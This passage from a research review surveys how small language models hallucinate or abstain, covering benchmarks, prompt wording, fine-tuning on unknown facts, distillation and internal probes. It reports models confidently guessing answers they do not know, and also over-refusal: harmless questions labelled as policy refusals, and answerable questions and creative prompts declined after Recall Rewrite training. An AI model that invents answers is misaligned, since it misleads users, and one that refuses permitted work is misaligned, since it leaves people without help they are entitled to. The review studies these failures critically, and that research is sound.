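| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 34.3% | 36.0% | 100% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 48.3% | 5.7% | 92.5% | 89% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 24 billion | 44.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% | 94% |

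Meng and colleagues call every abstention on an answerable question unnecessary, which overstates over-abstention because the model may not have known the answer.

Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are almost the same size but behaved in opposite ways. Llama-3-8B answered nearly everything, including most of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-8B declined all of the unanswerable questions, but also more than a third of those that had answers. Qwen3.5-9B struck the best balance between answering and declining, ahead of a Mistral model more than twice its size.

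The last column makes that balance look less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions, but on only 49 of the 448 answerable ones that it did not answer correctly (11%). The Mistral model abstained on 6% of such questions. So both models usually declined questions that had no answer, but rarely declined answerable ones when they didn't know the answer. Some answers may have been marked wrong because the grading accepted only listed wordings, and some questions were multiple-choice, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. Neither seems likely to account for the whole difference.

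The wording of the unanswerable questions may explain part of this result. Meng and colleagues used 120 separate questions to train a simple classifier to detect unanswerable questions from only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. When given a random unanswerable question and a random answerable one, the classifier gave the unanswerable one a higher score for being unanswerable about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were more typical of the invented, unanswerable questions. A language model could pick up the same signs and decline to answer without using any information about what it knows.

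Qwen2.5-1.5B has a low hallucination rate for a different reason. It labelled 67.13% of its replies across the whole test as policy refusals, although the questions were harmless and the prompt reserved that label for genuine policy or safety restrictions. It abstained on 99 of the 213 unanswerable questions and gave a policy refusal on the other 114. Counting all non-answers together would give the model a perfect score on the unanswerable questions, even though it used the wrong label for more than half of them.

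Meng and colleagues also measured overestimation directly by asking the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. They grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Llama-3-8B had a gap of 57 percentage points and got only 34% of its answers right, so it must have been greatly overconfident. The gap was 54 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 48 for Qwen3.5-9B, 44 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 42 for Qwen3-8B. The Mistral model was the largest but did not have the smallest gap.

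Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a much larger set of invented subjects by recombining parts of real names and terms, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "hemophilia lymphoma". They kept 62,411 that did not appear in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, then asked models whether each subject existed, what it meant, or when or where it originated. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model did not abstain.

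The study tested five sizes of Qwen3 on smaller selections from the set. Averaged over the types of question and subject, the rate fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 13% at 4 billion, 9% at 8 billion and 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. In the Llama family, it rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion. The fall across the four smaller Qwen3 models is the clearest evidence that very small models guess more than somewhat larger ones from the same family.

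Differences between families were larger still. On the full set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 7.3% of the questions about invented things, Qwen2.5-7B 9.1%, Mistral-7B 33.9% and Gemma-3-12B 73.3%. Jung and Gonen also tested real terms that appear often in the text collection, and found that the models that abstained most on invented things tended to abstain more on these too. Llama's low answer rate may therefore come partly from a general tendency to decline.

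A reader could work out a plausible meaning for some of the invented terms, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", from their parts, but a model that did so would count as hallucinating. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that about one in six contained a false claim about a related subject.

Invented subjects may still be a useful substitute for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of subject, abstention rates on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real subjects, but only 0.322 with those on common subjects. Even when rates are correlated, they can differ widely. Gemma-2-9B abstained on about 85% of Jung and Gonen's questions and 2.5% of those in *KGHaluBench*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 92% and 31%, respectively. The *KGHaluBench* questions ask for 200 words on something real, which encourages a model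 to answer more than a short question about an unfamiliar name does.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a broader test, also found little benefit from size. It combines 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained almost equally often when they should have. Many of the questions require a model to detect missing information, which depends little on how many facts it has stored, so the result is better evidence about how carefully models read than about how well they judge the limits of their knowledge.

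### Whether a model declines the right questions

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models choose which questions to decline, since a model that declines at random could also have a high abstention rate. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

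A single reply doesn't show either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation by testing each model twice. The model may decline questions in the first test, but in the second it must answer every question it declined. For example, the invented model from the first section, after its training, might correctly answer two of the 70 questions it declined when forced to answer them.

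| | Right when it answers | Wrong when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first time | 18 | 12 |
| Declined the first time | 2 | 68 |

The method treats each yes-or-no outcome as the result of a hidden quantity crossing a cut-off. It assumes that the two hidden quantities follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, and finds the ρ that makes the four counts most likely. It then converts ρ to a rank correlation:

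Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

For these counts, ρ is about 0.90 and the index is about 0.89. A model with the same knowledge that declined 70 questions at random would have the same 70% abstention rate, but it would lose about 14 right answers instead of two, and its index would be zero. The calculation requires some abstentions, so it gives no result for a model that always answers.

The released models scored well below the invented one. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, Gemma-3-12B had an index of 0.36, Qwen3-32B 0.48, Mistral-Large 0.50, Llama-3.1-70B 0.52 and Qwen2.5-72B 0.54. Gemma, the smallest of these five, scored lowest, but Pan and colleagues found no strong correlation between the index and size across all 16 models they tested. Model family predicted the index better than size did. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while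 Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse.

Gemma-3-12B was the only one of the 16 models with a published size below 14 billion parameters. The study therefore provides much more evidence about differences among large models than about whether small ones are worse at choosing what to decline. Gemma-3-12B's result of 0.36 could reflect a real disadvantage of small models or a weakness of that particular model.

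### How the wording of the prompt changes the result

Meng and colleagues ran three of their models with different versions of the same instructions. The standard version tells the model it is a careful question-answering system and should abstain only if the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. The compact version offers the same choices in fewer words, and the delimited version puts them between markers.

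| Model | Version | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 8.2% | 12.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Compact | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Delimited | 2.4% | 69.0% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 27.7% | 32.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Compact | 36.2% | 12.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Delimited | 21.6% | 36.2% | 69.0% |
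| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Compact | 37.5% | 6.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Delimited | 44.2% | 1.7% | 27.7% |

Compared with the standard prompt, the compact version made Llama-3-8B abstain on over six times as many unanswerable questions, but made Qwen2.5-3B abstain on far fewer. Qwen looks much more cautious than Llama under the standard prompt, but much less cautious under the compact one. A ranking of small models by abstention may therefore change with the wording of the prompt.

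Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most extreme results. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions ranged from 0% to 94% across prompt versions. When the prompt removed the option to abstain and asked only for a best guess, the model answered 29.2% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 8.2% under the standard prompt. It could therefore have answered many of the questions on which it had abstained or made a policy refusal. At this size, the format of the instructions may affect abstention more than any estimate the model has of its own knowledge.

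The wording of the question also affects how often models abstain. Jung and Gonen's six main models did not abstain in 16.2% of replies when asked whether an invented thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, the rate on invented terms rose from under 3% to 35%. A question about meaning implies that the thing exists, as most users' questions do, so a test that only asks about existence will make models look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

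In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a prompt describing when a model should not answer raised abstention without significantly increasing unwarranted abstentions. Pan and colleagues found that such prompts mainly change how often a model declines. They gave five open models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. On average, the gap in abstention rates between the most and least cautious runs was about as large as the mean abstention rate. The Refusal Index changed much less. A cautious prompt thus reduced wrong answers but did little to help a model pick out the questions it would get wrong. Gemma-3-12B was again an exception. Its index varied more than twice as much as any other model's, so its score of 0.36 is also the least certain.

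### When the answer should be in a document

Developers often give a small model documents so that it doesn't have to rely on stored facts. This removes one cause of false answers, but the model still has to detect when the documents don't contain the answer.

In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025), JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI tested this with a benchmark called RIKER. It generates documents from a database of invented facts, such as the parties, dates and payments in a set of leases. Because the database also records which clauses each lease leaves out, the test can include questions about things that appear in none of the documents. No person or language model has to judge whether an answer is right, and new documents can replace the old ones if models may have trained on them.

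Models that were good at finding facts in the documents could still fabricate others, and the fabrication rate of several models rose above 70%. The best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, but their accuracy dropped considerably with longer documents. Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting fabrication are separate abilities, so a developer who tests a model only on questions that the documents answer will miss its tendency to fabricate.

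Pan and colleagues found a similar result in a set of models that included a small one. They combined ordinary Wikipedia questions with an equal number of questions that came with a text lacking the answer. Their five open models had an average Refusal Index of 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions alone and 0.32 on the mixture. For Gemma-3-12B, the index fell from 0.36 to 0.12, so the questions it declined had almost no relation to the ones it would get wrong.

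### Separating size from training

Released models of different sizes usually also differ in their training text, fine-tuning and age. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, for example, come from different companies. Even the Qwen3 models, which share a developer, may not have gone through the same training at every size. Jung and Gonen do not establish why the rate of invention jumps between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

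Pairs of models that share a size and a starting point show more about the effect of training. Jung and Gonen compared three specialised models with general ones, using invented terms from the relevant field. Gemma-3-4B replied without abstaining to 90% of questions about invented medical terms, while the medical version, MedGemma-4B, did so for 47%. Specialised versions of Mistral-7B abstained less often than the general model. The rate of non-abstaining replies was 67% for Mistral-7B and 76% for BioMistral on medical terms, and 64% for Mistral-7B and 90% for the legal model SaulLM on legal terms. Further training therefore changed the rate by between 9 and 43 percentage points with no change in size.

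Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in larger models. They compared two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary versions they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. On mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave more correct answers than its ordinary version but was also more likely to answer when essential information was missing.

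None of these comparisons can rule out an effect of size on guessing, and the decline from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in Qwen3 suggests one at the smaller sizes. A proper test would require models of several sizes with the same pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and prompts. It would also require checking which facts each model had learned, because the same fine-tuning example can contain a fact that a large model already knows but a small one does not.

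## Experiments on how fine-tuning data teaches a model to guess

The people who write fine-tuning examples usually know the answers or look them up, but the model trained on those examples may not know them. Developers also often use the same examples for models of several sizes. Several research groups have therefore sorted fine-tuning examples by whether a particular model already knew the answer, and measured how training on the unknown ones affects the model. They find that this training can make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. There is less evidence that it also makes a model more willing to answer questions about things it never knew.

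### The mismatch argument

Leo Gao described the problem in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning trains a system to imitate experts' demonstrations, as supervised fine-tuning does, and Gao pointed out that the expert may know more than the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Goldberg asked why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues list all three among the early sources of the conjecture that fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucination.

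The model tested by Gekhman and colleagues never correctly answered the question of where Benedict is. Fine-tuning it on an example that gives the answer "Hubbard County" makes those words more likely after that question, although the model has no stored fact to support them. One such example has little effect. Across thousands of them, the names and answers differ, but a definite answer always follows an unfamiliar name, and that pattern is much easier to learn than the facts themselves. Conversely, if the person writing the examples declines questions that the model could answer, training encourages it to abstain too often.

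A model's size affects which fine-tuning examples are unknown to it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on the same 10,000 questions, each with a correct answer. The large model already knows 80% of the answers and the small one knows 30%, so 2,000 examples are unknown to the large model and 7,000 to the small one. If the developer removes the 2,000 that the large model does not know, at least 5,000 of the remaining 8,000 are still unknown to the small one. A set of examples that suits the large model can therefore teach the small one to guess.

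Questions need to be sorted into known and unknown separately for each model, even when the models are similar in size. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted 169,164 questions for two models and found that 71,855 were unknown to Qwen2-7B and 67,324 to LLaMA3-8B.

### Varying the share of unknown examples

Most of the later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They sorted questions into four grades, from HighlyKnown to Unknown, and built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is. None of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers trained the model for up to 50 epochs (complete passes through the set) and tracked its accuracy throughout.

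The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, training without the Unknown examples gave nearly the same accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned every example, and its accuracy was clearly lower when the training set included Unknown examples than when they were removed.

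A simple equation described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole set, and u is the same figure for Unknown examples. Learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. For the two invented models, the equation gives an accuracy of 41% if the set is 80% known and 33% if it is 30% known, a gap of 8 points from the mixture alone. This is only an illustration, because the numbers in the equation come from one model, PaLM 2-S.

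The harm also spread to seven kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning sets, though the effect was less than half as large. For example, learning unknown locations could increase errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers without stored facts to support them.

They also trained on one grade of example at a time. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs, first on all test questions and then on those the model had known best.

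| Grade of training examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, best point | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown examples alone, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. The best training examples were MaybeKnown facts, rather than the facts it recalled most reliably. Training on MaybeKnown facts improved its recall of other half-learned facts and barely reduced its recall of the most reliable ones.

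Stopping fine-tuning early is the simplest remedy, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

The experiment measures only one kind of overestimation. Except in a side test that used "I don't know" as the training answer, the model answered every question before and after the damage. Its hallucination rate was therefore 100% throughout, but its share of wrong answers rose because it could no longer produce facts it had known.

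### New facts that disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the problem as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

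Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell more on half-learned facts, from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions.

Training only on well-known facts lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to under 5%. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, even after training only on MaybeKnown facts, about 9% of Qwen2-7B's best-known questions dropped to one of the two lowest grades, though only about 1% of LLaMA3-8B's did. Some of these changes come from randomness in the sorting, but removing unknown examples evidently does not protect everything a model knows.

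Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts with much less forgetting. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts and freeze a copy of it. They then train it on all the facts, penalizing it when its next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, while the model learned almost as many new facts as before. For developers who don't want the model to learn new facts at all, a second remedy trains only the attention layers, which move information between words. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the Unknown facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts.

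To find out why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, the researchers taught the model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 new places, forgetting fell steadily as the share of random characters in the names grew, from 10.3 points down to 2.1 for pure codes.

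They explain this with a model of memory in which every name has an internal representation (a list of numbers) that points to its answer. Learning a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between the two names:

disturbance = learning rate × effect on the old answer × overlap between the names

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece thus also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Over many new facts, these pushes partly cancel out, but the total disturbance still typically grows with √(S/d), where S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one, and d is the length of the representation. Four times as many new facts would double the disturbance, and a representation four times as long would halve it. The model forgets a fact when the disturbance exceeds that fact's margin, which is the lead the right answer had over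 the next best one.

If this account is right, small models are at a disadvantage because their representations are generally shorter and more of their facts have small margins. But Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and their evidence on size comes from only three models, too few to establish a trend. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 18 points lower after regular fine-tuning than after training on known facts alone, and the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 11 to 12 points lower. The comparison also leaves out the main reason for expecting size to matter, because the researchers sorted the facts separately for each model instead of giving every model the same set.

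### Unfamiliar categories and unfamiliar people

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that how unknown examples are spread across subjects matters more than their total share. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about known and unknown people.

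When every question about one attribute, such as the major, concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real-world questions from Wikidata. The researchers then replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions about one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy declined slowly at first if they kept the remaining known questions, but even a few unknown questions lowered it severely if they removed the known ones. This is worrying because small models are more likely to lack any knowledge of an entire category. Early stopping is also less reassuring given these results, since training in these experiments lasted only three epochs by default.

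Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention, the weight the model gives each earlier word when it produces the next one. The model gave less weight to a person's name when a larger share of the people in the fine-tuning data were unknown to it. A model that makes little use of the name can still produce a plausible major, but not the right one. The damage spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with the same meaning. Accuracy fell by about 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by about 7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

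The damage was also surprisingly easy to repair. Dang and colleagues trained the model mostly on unknown facts and saved some known ones for the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the total, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples in shuffled order helped much less. Recall improved even for attributes that the final examples did not cover. This suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge but had stopped using it. If so, these errors are closer to the errors on known facts that Simhi and colleagues described than to ignorance.

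Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found overconfidence at an earlier stage of training. They trained small models (about 44 million parameters by default) from scratch on biographies of invented people. At first, the models learned only which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common overall. After a plateau in performance, they began to learn facts about individuals and, at the same time, became overconfident about people who were not in their training data.

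Without any fine-tuning, Zucchet and colleagues' models favoured particular wrong answers about people they had not seen, whereas an ideal model would give each answer a probability that matches how common it is. Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know therefore cannot be the only source of confident guessing. The models were still less confident about these people than about people they had seen, and further training could use that difference.

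When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped recall recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention remained stable, unlike in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention, and conclude that new facts corrupt the layers that store old ones. The two studies differ in model size, training text and how they measured attention, so both kinds of damage may be real.

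### Answers written by a larger model

Developers often fine-tune a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. By the mismatch argument, these answers are risky examples because the larger model generally knows more. If the large model from the invented example wrote all 10,000 answers, at least 5,000 would state facts that it knows and the small model doesn't. Up to 2,000 more would be the large model's guesses, probably written just as fluently.

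Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gave an early warning in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). According to Li and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning mainly taught models the style of the examples and not the facts, so they could state falsehoods confidently. A small model that copies the style of a well-informed one can easily seem to know as much.

Gekhman and colleagues describe a closer test by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on answers from the pretrained model itself and on answers from a version that could consult retrieved documents. Training on the document-based answers made the model less factual, even though those answers should have been more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the documents brought in facts the model did not know.

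Kaplan and colleagues provide more recent evidence from Alpaca, a set of instructions whose responses Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 of these examples and tested it on separate facts. Accuracy ended at 79.5%, compared with 82.0% before fine-tuning and a peak of 86.9% across all their training runs. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%, and an automatic judge of response quality rated the model slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. (Self-distillation is a different thing from distillation, despite the name. The frozen copy is the model's own earlier version, so it has no outside facts to pass on.)

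Distillation is a plausible cause of factual errors, but these studies don't show how much it contributes. The loss of 2.5 points from the starting level is modest, and Kaplan and colleagues did not compare Alpaca with responses from another source. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a small model on different sets of a larger model's answers, one set limited to facts the small model already knows.

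### Matching the answers to the model's knowledge

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a test of that kind with answers written by volunteers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 questions and answers from the public Open Assistant collection, after changing the answers to fit what the model knew. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, a larger model writes five questions, and the small model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The larger model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

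About 79% of the factual claims passed this test, so roughly one in five was unknown to the model. This is a much smaller mismatch than in the invented example, where 70% of the examples were unknown to the small model.

The researchers compared Recall Rewrite with several alternatives. They asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results.

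| Training answers | People declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The untrained model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original answers without low-confidence claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own answers did not help, because a pretrained model also invents facts. Removing claims to which the model gave a low probability worked better, cutting unsupported claims by about a third with almost no loss of supported ones (calculated from the table). Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by almost four-fifths, but it also lost half of the supported ones and declined to answer for half of the people. Its score on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, rose from 34 to 76, but Becker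 and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, so a model that always declined would score 100.

In the most informative part of the study, only the share of known claims varied. Every version used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | People declined, of 500 | Share of biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
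| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose ordinary answers were limited to known facts learned to decline often. When the ordinary answers also contained unknown facts, the training data no longer reliably paired not knowing something with declining, and the model answered. This is what the mismatch argument predicts. However, going from half known facts to none changed little, so the relationship was far from linear. The known-only answers were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two sets. The researchers tried this with only one base model.

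Becker and colleagues also tested Recall Rewrite on UnknownBench, which pairs answerable questions with questions that contain false premises or invented things. The table shows the share of each kind that the models declined to answer. The figures for answerable questions were calculated from the published scores.

| Question set | Unanswerable, original answers | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, original answers | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
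|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with invented words (RefuNQ) | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline more unanswerable questions, but also about twice as many answerable ones. On false premises, refusals rose more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. Some of the extra refusals on answerable questions may have been justified, but others were clearly unnecessary. On a separate instruction-following test, the model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Much of the improvement therefore came from declining more often, and less of it from choosing better what to decline.

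Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 applied the same idea by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with its pretraining knowledge. This may be one reason why Llama-3.1-8B declined so many more questions than Gemma-2-9B in *KGHaluBench*. Later training can also change how often a model declines. Becker and colleagues found that the official OLMo 3 7B model declined 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning and 200 after preference training.

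### Whether forgetting and guessing are separate causes

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know could increase false answers by making it forget what it knew, or by making it more willing to answer questions it never knew the answer to. These two causes would produce different results.

| What researchers could measure | If the model forgets | If the model learns to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it used to answer correctly | More wrong answers | Little change |
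| Questions it could never answer | Little change | Fewer abstentions |
| Effect of new facts about random codes | Little harm | As much harm as realistic names |

Kaplan and colleagues find it hard to reconcile their results with the idea that the model lost facts because it learned to guess. Random codes and realistic names give a model the same training in answering about unfamiliar things, but only the realistic names caused much forgetting. This is good evidence that learned guessing did not cause the forgetting. We can't infer much from it about whether the model also learned to guess, because the researchers tested only questions that the model had once answered correctly. A model that had begun to invent a country for every unfamiliar place could still have answered all of those correctly.

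The evidence for learned guessing comes from questions beyond the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues summarise *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) as finding that a fine-tuned model responds to unknown questions by imitating the responses in its unknown training examples. If those examples all give a name or a date, the model will tend to give one too. Becker and colleagues' experiment with a fixed number of refusals also supports learned guessing. Forgetting cannot easily explain its result, because a model that had merely lost some facts would have had more reason to decline, yet the models trained on unknown claims declined far less.

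The two causes therefore seem separable, though nobody in these studies measured both in the same model. An experiment could do this by fine-tuning a model on random codes, which cause little forgetting, together with some examples of declining to answer, and then testing its accuracy on the old facts and how often it answers questions about unfamiliar names.

The distinction affects which remedy a developer should choose. Early stopping and self-distillation protect facts that a model already has, but they do not teach it to decline when it lacks the answer. The frozen copy that Kaplan and colleagues used was trained only on questions followed by answers, so keeping a model close to that copy would probably preserve its habit of answering along with its facts.

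## Measurements inside small models before they answer

Training can teach a small model to decline the right questions only if something in the model differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Several research groups have looked for such a difference in the numbers a model computes after reading a question and before it starts to reply. They found clear signs that a question has no answer, though models often answer anyway. Signs that the model itself lacks a particular fact are weaker. In one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the wording of the question predicted errors almost as well as these numbers did.

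### Reading a model's state and changing it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 2,048 numbers. The last layer's state at the end of the question determines the probabilities for the first word of the reply.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these states. They collect the states for many questions and label each one by what the model did next, for example "declined" or "answered wrongly". They then look for weights that give a high total for one label and a low total for the other. If the weights also sort new questions correctly, the states contain information about the label.

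The model may still not use that information. To find out, researchers add something to the state, or strengthen or weaken one of the components that produce it, and check whether the reply changes.

### The margin between answering and declining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters leaned towards answering. Half of their 3,000 questions had no supported answer. Some of these were about unsolved problems or future events, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and others came with a set of documents that was missing one needed to answer the question.

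Just before it replies, a model gives every token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then calculated

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. For one unanswerable question, Qwen3.5-4B had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

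Nguyen and colleagues used AUROC to test how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average was 0.811. The table gives each model's average over the three sets of questions, with a margin of zero as the line between answering and declining.

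| Model | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.723 | 32% | 39% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.818 | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.761 | 34% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.750 | 41% | 25% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 0.813 | 32% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 21% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.821 | 11% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.878 | 26% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.875 | 36% | 9% |
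| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.859 | 16% | 37% |
| Average | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

In all five families, the larger model separated the questions better on average. This is some of the best evidence that the internal sign is poorer in small models. But the larger model did not always answer fewer unanswerable questions. The larger Ministral answered 36% of them and the smaller one 24%, because the larger one had a stronger overall tendency to answer.

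A model can also have a signal that separates answerable from unanswerable questions well, but use a poor cut-off for declining. On the questions with a missing document, Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.875. It declined 98% of the unanswerable questions but also 74% of those it had the documents to answer, so a different cut-off would have worked much better.

Some of the separation may come from the style of the questions, which was enough to identify most of the unanswerable ones in *Know2Guess*. Nguyen and colleagues compare their approach with eight others, but none uses only the questions' wording.

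### An early push and a late correction

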